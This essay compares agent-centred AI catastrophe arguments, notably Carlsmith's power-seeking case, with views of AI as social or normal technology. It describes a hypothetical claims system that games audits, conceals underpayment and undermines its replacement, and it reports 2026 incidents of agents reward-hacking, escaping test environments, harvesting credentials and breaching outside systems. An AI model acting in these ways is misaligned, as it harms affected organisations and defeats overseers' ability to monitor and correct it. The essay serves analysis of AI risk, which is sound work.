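# Replacing human mental work without building a human mind: displacement, dependence and the risk of rogue AI agents

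## What it means to replace a function without copying the agent

In 1785 Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom, a machine that weaves cloth with little manual work, and its descendants eventually took over the trade of Britain's hand-loom weavers. The loom does a weaver's work without having a weaver's body or mind. Artificial intelligence (AI), which includes computer systems that translate, diagnose and write programs, now replaces a good deal of mental work in the same way. Many people who study AI's dangers fear a system that pursues its own aims and escapes human control. Others fear that machines will do people's work so well, and so obediently, that people lose their income, their skills and their control over events.

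Cartwright designed his first loom before he had ever seen anyone weave, according to an account of the invention that Guest reprinted in *The Steam Loom* in 1823. When some gentlemen from Manchester told him that a weaving machine was impracticable, he replied that an automaton had lately played chess in London and that weaving could hardly be harder. He didn't know that the automaton had a human player hidden inside it, which weakened his argument. He thought plain weaving consisted of three movements in succession, and he had a carpenter and a smith build a machine to repeat them. Two strong men could work it only slowly and for a short time. After taking out the patent, he looked at how other people wove and redesigned the machine to work much more like theirs. The story may be too tidy, as inventors' stories often are, but it shows that a substitute can use parts of the human method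 without copying the person who does the work.

A function is a job described by its inputs and results, whoever or whatever does it. In weaving, the input is yarn and the result is cloth of a certain width and closeness. A functional substitute is a system that delivers the results without working the way a human does. The steam loom was a very successful one. Guest, an enthusiast, estimated that a factory with 200 steam looms, 25 men and 100 workers under twenty wove 700 pieces of shirting a week. By his estimate, hand weavers would have needed 875 looms for the same output, and the work would have supported more than 2,000 people, including children and the old. The description of the function covers only yarn and cloth, so it leaves these people out.

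### Function, agent and mind

Doing a job, being an agent and having a mind can each occur without the others, though people discussing AI often conflate them. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards goals, and it need not be conscious or humanlike. Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming any subjectivity, which is in some tension with what philosophers mean by "agent". A humanlike mind understands what it is doing and has experiences.

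The loom does a job without being an agent or a mind. So does AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that otherwise takes laboratory work. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) notes that people do not usually count AlphaFold as an agent, because it takes no action beyond predicting.

AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has no job and no humanlike mind, but it is a fair example of an agent because it chooses moves based on where they are likely to lead. Much simpler things have some agency too. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it has some claim to being an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind.

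Minds without agency are harder to find. A dreamer has experiences without acting or working for anyone. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, still have intact minds and goals but almost no means of acting on them. A weaver whose trade has disappeared still has a mind and plans, but no function to use them for.

Real systems mix these properties. A robot vacuum cleaner does a household job and has a little agency. A driverless taxi needs much more, because the passenger names a destination and the car has to make every decision along the way, sometimes too quickly to consult anyone.

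### Floridi's agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) writes, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." He is discussing large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of text to produce more of it. In his view, they act successfully and improve through feedback without understanding anything. He grants them agency but denies it to a sea wave, which also affects the world but cannot learn to do so better. Montanucci (2026), in *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, a review of Floridi's later book on the subject, lists his criteria for an agent, which must interact with its surroundings, have some autonomy and adapt. On this account, AI lacks intention, consciousness and purposes of its own.

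In an interview (Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis, 2025), Floridi points out that a visitor who finds clean dishes cannot tell from them whether the host or the dishwasher cleaned them, or anything else about the process or the kind of thing that carried it out. He also imagines a person and a machine assembling a million-piece jigsaw on either side of a transparent screen. The person sees a Renaissance fresco emerging. The machine has only blank white pieces, but it still finishes the picture by matching their shapes.

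The sociologist Elena Esposito (2025) reaches a similar view in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* by looking at the history of programming. She argues that machine translation became good once programmers stopped trying to teach computers grammar and had them look for regularities in large amounts of multilingual text. Programs now translate Chinese although neither they nor their programmers know the language.

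Floridi's examples of AI failure, such as a chatbot that could not name Laura's mother's only daughter in January 2023, are out of date. His thesis still stands because it concerns how the systems work, not how well. But if clean dishes prove nothing about how they were washed, we also can't tell from the washing method whether dishes will come out clean. For the same reason, AI's lack of understanding doesn't establish a limit on what it will be able to do.

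Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think that Floridi has it backwards. In their view, an agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, have norms (what counts as good or bad for it) that arise from that self-maintenance, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, because it builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because sugar keeps it going, and it does the swimming. A language model meets none of them, since engineers maintain it, its training objective comes from outside, and it responds only when prompted. But it does contain a compressed version of what millions of people have written, so Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call it "(collective) intelligence without agency".

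Barandiaran and Almendros give a persuasive account of what living things have and software lacks, but their criteria are too strict to be a guide to danger. Software without a metabolism can still take a bank's deposits. They themselves accept that a model moves some way towards being a source of action when it is extended to give itself commands and use tools.

Chai and Railton raise a different difficulty for Floridi. They argue that agency and intelligence develop together, because acting on an expectation is a way to learn whether it was right. AlphaZero's developers reported that its play improved as they removed human input. If this holds generally, Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence is temporary, and firms that want better substitutes for human work will end up building better agents. Much of the dispute about AI risk is over whether they will have to.

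### Agency in degrees

People disagree about whether AI systems are agents partly because they want a yes-or-no answer. Floridi's criteria for agency are broad. *From AI to Octopi and Back*, a philosophical paper on these criteria, objects that an octopus's tentacle meets them. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) proposes instead that agency has five dimensions and that a system can score high on some and low on others.

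| Dimension | What it measures | Minimal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out certain states in many situations, and holding on to them when something disturbs them | Bacteria, a chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; at higher levels, relying on what it has learned more than on what a designer built in | Animals, game-playing programs that learn |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | Animals, goal-directed robots |
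| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time, and valuing a step for what it makes possible later | Scrub jays, systems that learn from reward |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that the agent can examine and revise | Humans, perhaps some other animals |

A system must have some goal-directedness to be an agent at all. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung ascribes a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict or explain what it does. This helps with a chess engine that is trying to capture the opponent's queen, but not with a pocket calculator, which has no state that it keeps seeking out. The remaining dimensions of agency are logically independent of one another, so system A is more of an agent than system B, without qualification, only if A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore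 cannot be ranked.

A system's profile can also change quickly. Dung placed chatbots near the bottom for autonomy and efficacy because they did nothing until someone typed and then produced only text, which was a fair description of the products of the time. Chai and Railton point out that AI systems now pilot vehicles and make financial trades. A language model that scores low in a chat window scores much higher once a firm connects it to a payment system and leaves it running overnight.

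None of Dung's dimensions mentions consciousness. Dung leaves open whether a system could score at the top on all of them and feel nothing, but the definition applies either way. A system does not need a mind to make people obsolete, as the loom did to weavers, or to pursue a goal against its owner's wishes, in Dung's sense of having a goal. So an inference that many sceptics find natural is invalid. Esposito holds that because algorithms have no minds, fears that they will make us obsolete or rebel are groundless, though she does warn about bias and about results that nobody can check.

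### A claims office

Suppose an insurer employs 200 claims assessors. When a policyholder reports a burst pipe or a dented car, an assessor reads the policy, studies the photographs and the repair estimate, sometimes visits, and decides what the firm will pay. Described as a function, the job takes in a claim and produces a decision, with a sum and a reason.

In the first year the firm buys an AI system that sorts claims and drafts letters. In the second year it begins to settle small claims by itself. Over the third and fourth years it takes on larger claims while assessors check a sample, and the firm stops hiring and training new assessors. By the end of the fifth year no assessors remain. A few managers monitor cost, speed and complaints, all of which have improved. The firm never set out to acquire an agent, but it has one to some degree. The system requests documents, waits for them,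 weighs them and pays out money, so it scores well above zero for planning and efficacy.

A threat model describes, step by step, how a harm comes about and what would have to be true for it to happen. In an agent-centred threat model, the harm comes from an AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Suppose the insurer's supplier trains the system to keep costs and complaints low, but training leaves it with the slightly different goal of keeping its own scores high. Because audits threaten those scores, the system works out which claims the auditors tend to sample and handles them with care, while it underpays the rest and words its reports to hide the difference. When the managers plan to replace it, it uses its access to their records to make the replacement look worse. The worry about power-seeking is a larger-scale version of this story, in which a capable agent gathers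 resources and resists correction whatever its goal is.

On the replacement route, the system settles claims as ordered, accurately by the firm's standards and without deception. The 200 assessors lose their jobs, and competitors follow because they cannot otherwise match the firm's costs. With no juniors in training, fewer people each year can tell a fair settlement from a poor one. The assessors could also refuse to apply a rule they thought dishonest, warn a regulator or go on strike, though no description of the function includes these things. If the board now decides to reject every doubtful claim, the system does so the same day. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that, across society, automata that work in language remove people, along with their capacity to disobey and resist, from the sources of power. Those who class AI as a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy, reply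 that people have long lived with such impersonal machinery and have learned to govern it. Those who speak of gradual disempowerment expect the loss to spread through more and more workplaces until people have little influence over the economy or the state.

The replacement route brings the claims office both displacement and dependence. Displacement means that people lose a role, along with its income and influence, because a machine fills it. Hand-loom weavers are the standard example. Their wages and working conditions deteriorated once factory looms came to dominate (MIT Stone Center, 2026). The economist David Ricardo had expected machinery to benefit workers, but in 1821 he conceded that it might "render the population redundant" (quoted in Knowable Magazine). Dependence means that people cannot give up a system without unacceptable losses, because the skills, staff or alternatives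 are gone.

Displacement affects the assessors, while dependence affects the insurer and its customers, and either can occur alone. If the firm dismissed all 200 assessors and the system broke down three days later, it could rehire most of them within a week, so there would be displacement but hardly any dependence. If it instead kept all 200 on full pay for five years to approve whatever the system proposed, nobody would have lost a job, but perhaps nobody could still assess a claim unaided. People notice at once when they lose their jobs, whereas dependence may stay hidden until the system fails or the supplier doubles the price. An early steam-weaving factory near Manchester burnt down soon after 1790, and Guest reports that nobody in Lancashire tried steam weaving again for many years. The cloth trade could carry on without it because the county still had plenty of people who could weave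 by hand.

An insurer without assessors is not a catastrophe, if a catastrophe is harm to whole societies that they cannot readily undo. A test for hidden goals would find nothing wrong with the obedient system, since it has none. The off switch would work, but claims would then pile up with nobody to assess them. The question is whether replacing human mental work in this way across offices, hospitals, courts and ministries can lead to catastrophe, and whether precautions against a rogue agent would do anything to prevent it.

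## The case that catastrophe needs an agent

People who hold the agent-centred view worry far more about the insurer's scheming claims system than about its obedient one. Both can do harm, but only the scheming system tries to stop people from fixing the problem. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out this view carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would be one, and he thinks a permanent loss of power to AI systems would almost certainly be another.

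### Why a planner would seek power

Suppose an AI system plans ahead and has a long-term goal, such as settling claims cheaply, proving theorems or winning chess tournaments. More money and computing power would help it reach any of these goals, and being switched off would prevent it from reaching them. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that planners with very different goals will therefore seek many of the same means. Carlsmith takes a list of these means from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. They are staying in operation, keeping present goals, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as a stock of options. The more options an agent has, the more likely one of them is to lead to something it ranks highly.

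He gives a small example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The company rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for spotting them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, because doing so helped them win. It isn't clear how much these players planned, so the example shows only that a system can learn to acquire a useful resource even when nobody rewards it for doing so.

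An AI system is aligned if it does what its developer or user intends. Carlsmith uses "misaligned" more narrowly, for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program is misaligned in this sense if it competently pursues something its designers didn't want, but only incompetent if it loses money because it misjudged a share price. In his version of instrumental convergence, Carlsmith argues that if a capable planner understands how power would help it, and some of its misaligned behaviour consists of planning towards a bad objective, we should by default expect it to seek power in some circumstances in ways its designers did not intend.

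In Carlsmith's account, much misaligned behaviour doesn't threaten humanity's future. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies town A but not town B, although its designers wanted it to supply both. People in town B may suffer badly, but he sees no threat to humanity as a whole because the system doesn't break into other computers to improve its calculations or stop engineers from taking the grid back.

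A system's goals may also give it little use for power. A system whose only goal is to settle today's claim gains nothing from influence next year, and a goal can include limits on how to reach it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise stress that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention, because whether it does depends on the system and its constraints. But as Chai and Railton point out, people use agents because they can't spell out every step in advance. An agent can therefore pursue the user's chosen goal by means the user doesn't want.

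### Faults that do not fight back

Carlsmith distinguishes passive damage from the damage done by a capable agent that works against the people trying to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is passive because, although it is hard to clean up, it isn't trying to spread. The damage from a computer virus is also passive. The virus is closer to an opponent because its author built it to copy itself, but it can't devise a response to a new defence.

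A software fault at the insurer might lead the system to underpay one claim in twenty. The fault does not change during an audit, so once complaints come in, an auditor can find the pattern and an engineer can repair the fault. If the system underpays as part of a plan, however, it has a reason to hide the pattern from the auditor, and the more capable the system is, the less a clean audit proves. Carlsmith concludes that a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not defend that power when people take it away. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it threatened humanity as a whole.

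None of this requires consciousness or a humanlike mind. Like Dung, Carlsmith asks only that the description help predict what the system does, so objecting that the system is not a mind doesn't answer the agent-centred view. A better objection would be that useful AI won't need to plan in this way, or that developers can reliably control what it plans for.

### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings. Such a system could predict, about as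 well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, plans without strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board.

He then makes six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability, April 2021 | A way it could fail |
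|---|---|---|
| Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress is too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems do the work as well |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training removes the tendency, or tests reveal it |
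| Some deployed systems seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Developers learn from smaller incidents |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People contain it after the early disasters |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems create a good future anyway |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the figures unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He notes that an estimate made this way could be too low, because a long chain of premises can push the product down artificially and a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. He warns that his estimate could also be too high,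 because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

The first two claims look much more likely to be true now than in 2021. AI companies are building agents that find previously unknown security flaws and work alone for many hours. If we set both claims to 100 per cent and keep his other figures, the result is about 10 per cent. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether developers can prevent power-seeking and whether people can contain it.

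Nobody would buy a visibly broken AI system, so the worrying case is a dangerous one that works well in every test. Carlsmith compares deploying such a system to giving more influence to laboratory chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and business strategies in return for food, but would seize power if that got them more food. If a pandemic broke out, or a rival country started using its own chimpanzees, somebody would probably give them more influence. Their good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence of what they would do with more freedom.

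Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, while people can still catch them, and he calls such incidents warning shots. They might prompt enough caution to prevent a catastrophe, as serious nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But a company that punishes a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people catch. More capable systems may show fewer problems because they can predict what their overseers will notice. Firms that have seen the danger may continue because their competitors do. His argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability or on a single AI taking over the world.

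A system might also bargain instead of fighting, since conflict harms both sides. Carlsmith accepts that people and AI systems might compromise by sharing power, but he doubts that this would be stable. If the systems had long-term goals and people had already failed to stop them once, the systems would still have reason to seek more power.

### What AI agents have done so far

Incidents of roughly the kind Carlsmith had in mind occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of the company's models, chiefly a research model it never intended to release, got out of their isolated test environment in July. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

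The agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI attributes the attack largely to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Most of the agents already had the correct answer through cheating, but they misjudged how the test worked and carried on for no benefit.

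Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and, without being asked, began to collect access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. This is the most relevant detail for instrumental convergence. Other agents refused to join in, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident also bears on whether agents resist correction. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected system. On 8 July, the day the timeline gives for the rebuilding, agents regained access to the internet. OpenAI does not report that they set out to defeat the repair, and they seem to have been looking for answers as before. Their intent made little difference to the engineers, because the agents had still found a new route after the repair, which contamination does not do after a clean-up. But people did eventually stop the agents,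 and OpenAI then quarantined the main model and delayed its largest training runs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents in its own records. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Across seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, four models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the case that worries Anthropic most, a model called Mythos 5 published malicious software despite considerable evidence that it was online, and 15 outside systems installed the software. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

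Anthropic's diagnosis is less dramatic than a machine revolt. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It did find recklessness, along with a habit of reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the model to continue. The company then built simulations to see how often its models would behave like this:

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 (newer) | Mythos 5.1 (newer) |
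|---|---|---|---|
| Took severely harmful action in a copy of the Mythos 5 incident | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Tried to leave the test environment during ordinary programming work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attacked a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the simulated attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic also tested a version of an older model, Opus 4.8, that it had trained to cheat more readily for reward. This version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, whereas the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. The sample was small, but the comparison suggests that a model that learns to cheat on tasks can also become more likely to break into other people's systems.

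Greater capability does not always mean worse alignment. Anthropic rated its Sonnet 5 model as less well aligned than recent, more capable ones. But a model that misbehaves less often can still pose more risk. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's release document for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the company considered that model its best aligned so far but also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk, because it could do more damage when it misbehaved.

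### Do such tests predict ordinary use?

The main objection is that these conditions were highly unusual. Developers gave models hacking tasks, some of them perhaps impossible, and switched off many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the model with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. When its newer models took harmful actions in the copied incident, their output always first identified the environment, correctly, as a simulation, so those actions are weak evidence of intent to cause real harm.

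However, the incidents harmed real organisations, whether or not the models treated their surroundings as real. In resampling experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Milder forms of the same biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes for five Claude models, although Anthropic had not designed that training to provoke it. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave many cases if companies run agents billions of times.

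Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Before release, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, and it later acknowledged that its testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its environment in the programming test, but Anthropic's automated audit found that its overall behaviour had become slightly worse.

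An outside review shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a lack of reported incidents. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", partly because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it was missing from the public record METR relied on.

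Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term goals might behave well in tests to get deployed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) places models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and looks for sabotage of safety research. Because of Carlsmith's concern, it also examines whether the models can tell a test from real use. The suspicion is reasonable, but it can make the agent-centred view impossible to refute if bad behaviour counts as evidence for it and good behaviour counts as deception. Other kinds of evidence can help. For example, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found weak signs that the model was sometimes less confident than it claimed.

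The incidents are good evidence that agents will use means their developers never intended, and will sometimes gather access because it is useful. They do not show a model with a long-term goal of its own. The catastrophic version of the argument requires something like such a goal, because an agent that needs access only to finish a task has little reason to keep it afterwards.

### Why displacement looks recoverable

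On the agent-centred view, displacement is serious but recoverable. The assessors who lose their jobs may never earn as much again, and whole towns may suffer with them. Reversing the change would take money and effort, but an obedient claims system wouldn't lobby against a new tax, sabotage a retraining scheme or fight a law that requires human assessors. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction between severe harm and an existential outcome, which requires that no realistic means of restoration remain. They accept that gradual delegation could in principle lead to such an outcome.

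On this view, dependence matters chiefly because it would help a hostile agent. Carlsmith includes making people more reliant on AI among the things a power-seeking system might do, and notes that such a system could control automated factories and power grids more easily than ones that need human labour. A firm with no assessors left would find it harder to shut down a system that had turned against it. Measures to keep AI aligned would then deserve priority, even for someone who cares deeply about jobs.

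The weak point is the assumption that people will correct a fault if it doesn't resist them. They first have to notice it and agree to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. Carlsmith argues that people might also fail to rein in dangerous agents, and his example of an unheeded warning is climate change, which scientists first calculated in 1896 and governments have discussed at a high level since the late 1960s. But no agent is needed to explain that failure. People haven't corrected the problem because many of them profit from its causes and no country wants to bear the cost alone, and both could be true of replacing human work.

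## The case that AI is machinery and social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, think the debate over whether AI systems are intelligent agents starts from a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare large models, the systems that generate text and images, with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market can do enormous damage without having any goals. For example, the price of petrol leaves out the harm from its carbon emissions, so drivers have little reason to think about that harm unless a government adds a tax. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues cite carbon emissions as something that markets miss, and they expect AI to go wrong in similar ways.

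### A summary that people can recombine

A social technology is an arrangement, such as a market or a bureaucracy, that processes information and coordinates people at scale. It works largely by leaving out detail. When rain spoils a harvest and the price of flour rises, a baker can use less flour without knowing about the rain. When a census puts a family under one of a few headings, officials can plan schools without meeting the family. Farrell and colleagues call summaries like these prices and census categories lossy, meaning they are incomplete and selective, and nobody can reconstruct the original information from them.

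On their account, a large language model is a lossy summary of written culture. People wrote an enormous amount of text, and by about 2000 nearly all of it was digital. Training breaks this text into words and estimates how probable long sequences of them are, so the resulting model can predict what comes next. Tens of thousands of paid workers then rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust it. Readers can use a library catalogue only to find books, but they can use a model to recombine what the books contain. For example, a model can rewrite a plain argument in flowery metaphors, or an ornate passage in plain prose.

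Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the answers. Floridi also denies that the models understand anything, but he grants them agency, whereas Farrell and colleagues see mostly the work of other people.

Farrell and colleagues reserve agency for beings that perceive a changing world, build and revise their own picture of it, and set themselves new goals. Without people who do this, print and markets would have nothing new to pass on. The researchers accept that a machine could have these abilities one day, and that some robotics researchers are working toward them. They don't expect developers to produce them by giving current models more data and computing power.

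### Coarse-graining, and who loses by it

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, explain why societies need such summaries. They start from the idea of bounded rationality, which comes from Herbert Simon, an early AI researcher who was also an economist and political scientist. Simon argued that people can't process enough information to find the best solution to a complicated problem, so they settle for one that is good enough. They also build institutions that do some of the thinking for them.

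The summaries these institutions use are coarse-grainings, which keep a few features of something complicated and drop the rest. Macaques use one when they exchange signals of submission. From these, each monkey can tell roughly who would beat whom without remembering every encounter. Prices and census categories serve a similar purpose for millions of strangers, and Farrell and Shalizi classify language models as coarse-grainings too.

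Coarse-graining usually helps some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain trade sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose, for illustration, that the top grade allowed 4 per cent dirt. A farmer whose wheat had 2 per cent dirt got no more for it than one whose wheat had 4. The owner of a grain elevator could buy wheat with 6 per cent dirt at the lower grade's price, mix it with an equal amount of the 2 per cent wheat, and sell it all as top grade. Elevator owners did profit by mixing across grades. Farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to mobilise against a system that looked so technical.

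A model's output can now replace a category of this kind. Suppose an electricity regulator receives 40,000 public comments on a plan for prepaid meters. Its staff used to file each comment under a heading such as cost or privacy, but now a language model groups and summarises them. It finishes in an afternoon and finds that many tenants don't control their own accounts, a problem for which the staff had no heading. But six people have written that the new meter cuts the power for a few seconds whenever it updates, which stops the dialysis machines they use at home. The model groups their comments with 900 complaints about reliability, which it summarises as a worry among some customers about short interruptions. The tenants benefit from the new method, but the six patients are worse off and may never learn why nobody acted on their comments.

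This regulator is imaginary, but Farrell and Shalizi take the weakness from a 2024 essay by Daniel Berliner, who argues that language models are good at finding broad patterns in public comments but poor at spotting the new information that makes consulting the public worthwhile. A tired clerk might also have missed the six letters, but one who notices an odd case can use it to rethink what the rule is for. An algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with great confidence. The old headings were also in plain language, so a patient could object that "reliability" was the wrong one. A model's internal groupings may match no human concept, which makes it harder to object to them or correct for what they leave out.

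An inaccurate summary can lead to deaths on a huge scale. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, so the central authorities took too much of the crop and more than 30 million people starved. This happened without a rogue machine, although the officials who reported the figures and the leaders who took the grain were agents. The example is evidence that a catastrophe can happen without an adversary. It also shows that a faulty measure does most harm when someone powerful acts on it and nobody can safely contradict it.

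Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could replace a bureaucracy outright, because officials must weigh aims that have no common measure. During the 1930s the American Work Projects Administration had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and spending to revive the economy. No formula settles such a choice, for officials or for a language model. Even if a model could propose a compromise as easily as officials could, somebody would still have to decide whose interests the compromise should favour, which is a political question.

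### The harms that come first

People who hold this view start their list of dangers with things that older social technologies have already done.

| Harm | In an older technology | In large models |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in rare cases | Central banks watched a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the crisis of 2008 | Models tend to be least accurate where their training data had few examples or none |
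| Shifts of power | Grain grades favoured elevator owners over farmers | A few owners of models can profit from what millions of people wrote |
| Homogenization | The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform | Models trained to work well on average may favour common views and styles |
| Lost livelihoods | New office systems displaced clerks, typists and the "human computers" who calculated by hand | Models may displace people who do mental work |

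Homogenization is the least certain of these. Farrell and colleagues point out that John Stuart Mill expected trade to have the opposite effect by introducing people to other ways of life. They suggest developers could preserve variety by having several models with different perspectives debate one another.

The errors in rare cases arise because training a statistical model for good average performance sacrifices some accuracy in unusual situations. A model should therefore do worse on strange insurance claims than on ordinary ones, but it could still do better than a human assessor on both. The insurer would then have no reason to keep the assessor for the difficult cases. Farrell and Shalizi's better point is that the model's output may give no sign that a case is unlike those it was trained on.

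### AI as normal technology

Another version of the machinery view concerns speed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. "Normal" is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

They separate the invention of an AI method from the development of products, the adoption of those products by users and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by using electric power in their old buildings, and saw large gains only after they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

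Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, an insurer's assessors may know which garages inflate their estimates, which a model can't learn from the policy documents.

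Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and distinguish it from capability. They think it is easier to deny very capable systems power than to do what Carlsmith concentrates on, which is to address their goals. They would give each system only the access it needs, audit and monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They think market forces will encourage this control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

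Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Research might likewise settle whether there is any risk of catastrophic misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power matter far more than misalignment. They doubt that these would end humanity's prospects, but consider them extremely serious.

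Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as the two acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before attacking a hospital's computers. The two rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses before attackers do. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission in an account of catastrophe.

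By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on AI's potential. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort responses by how seriously they take AI's potential and the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing professions tend to see only the obstacles and want to keep them. The three take both seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly society does.

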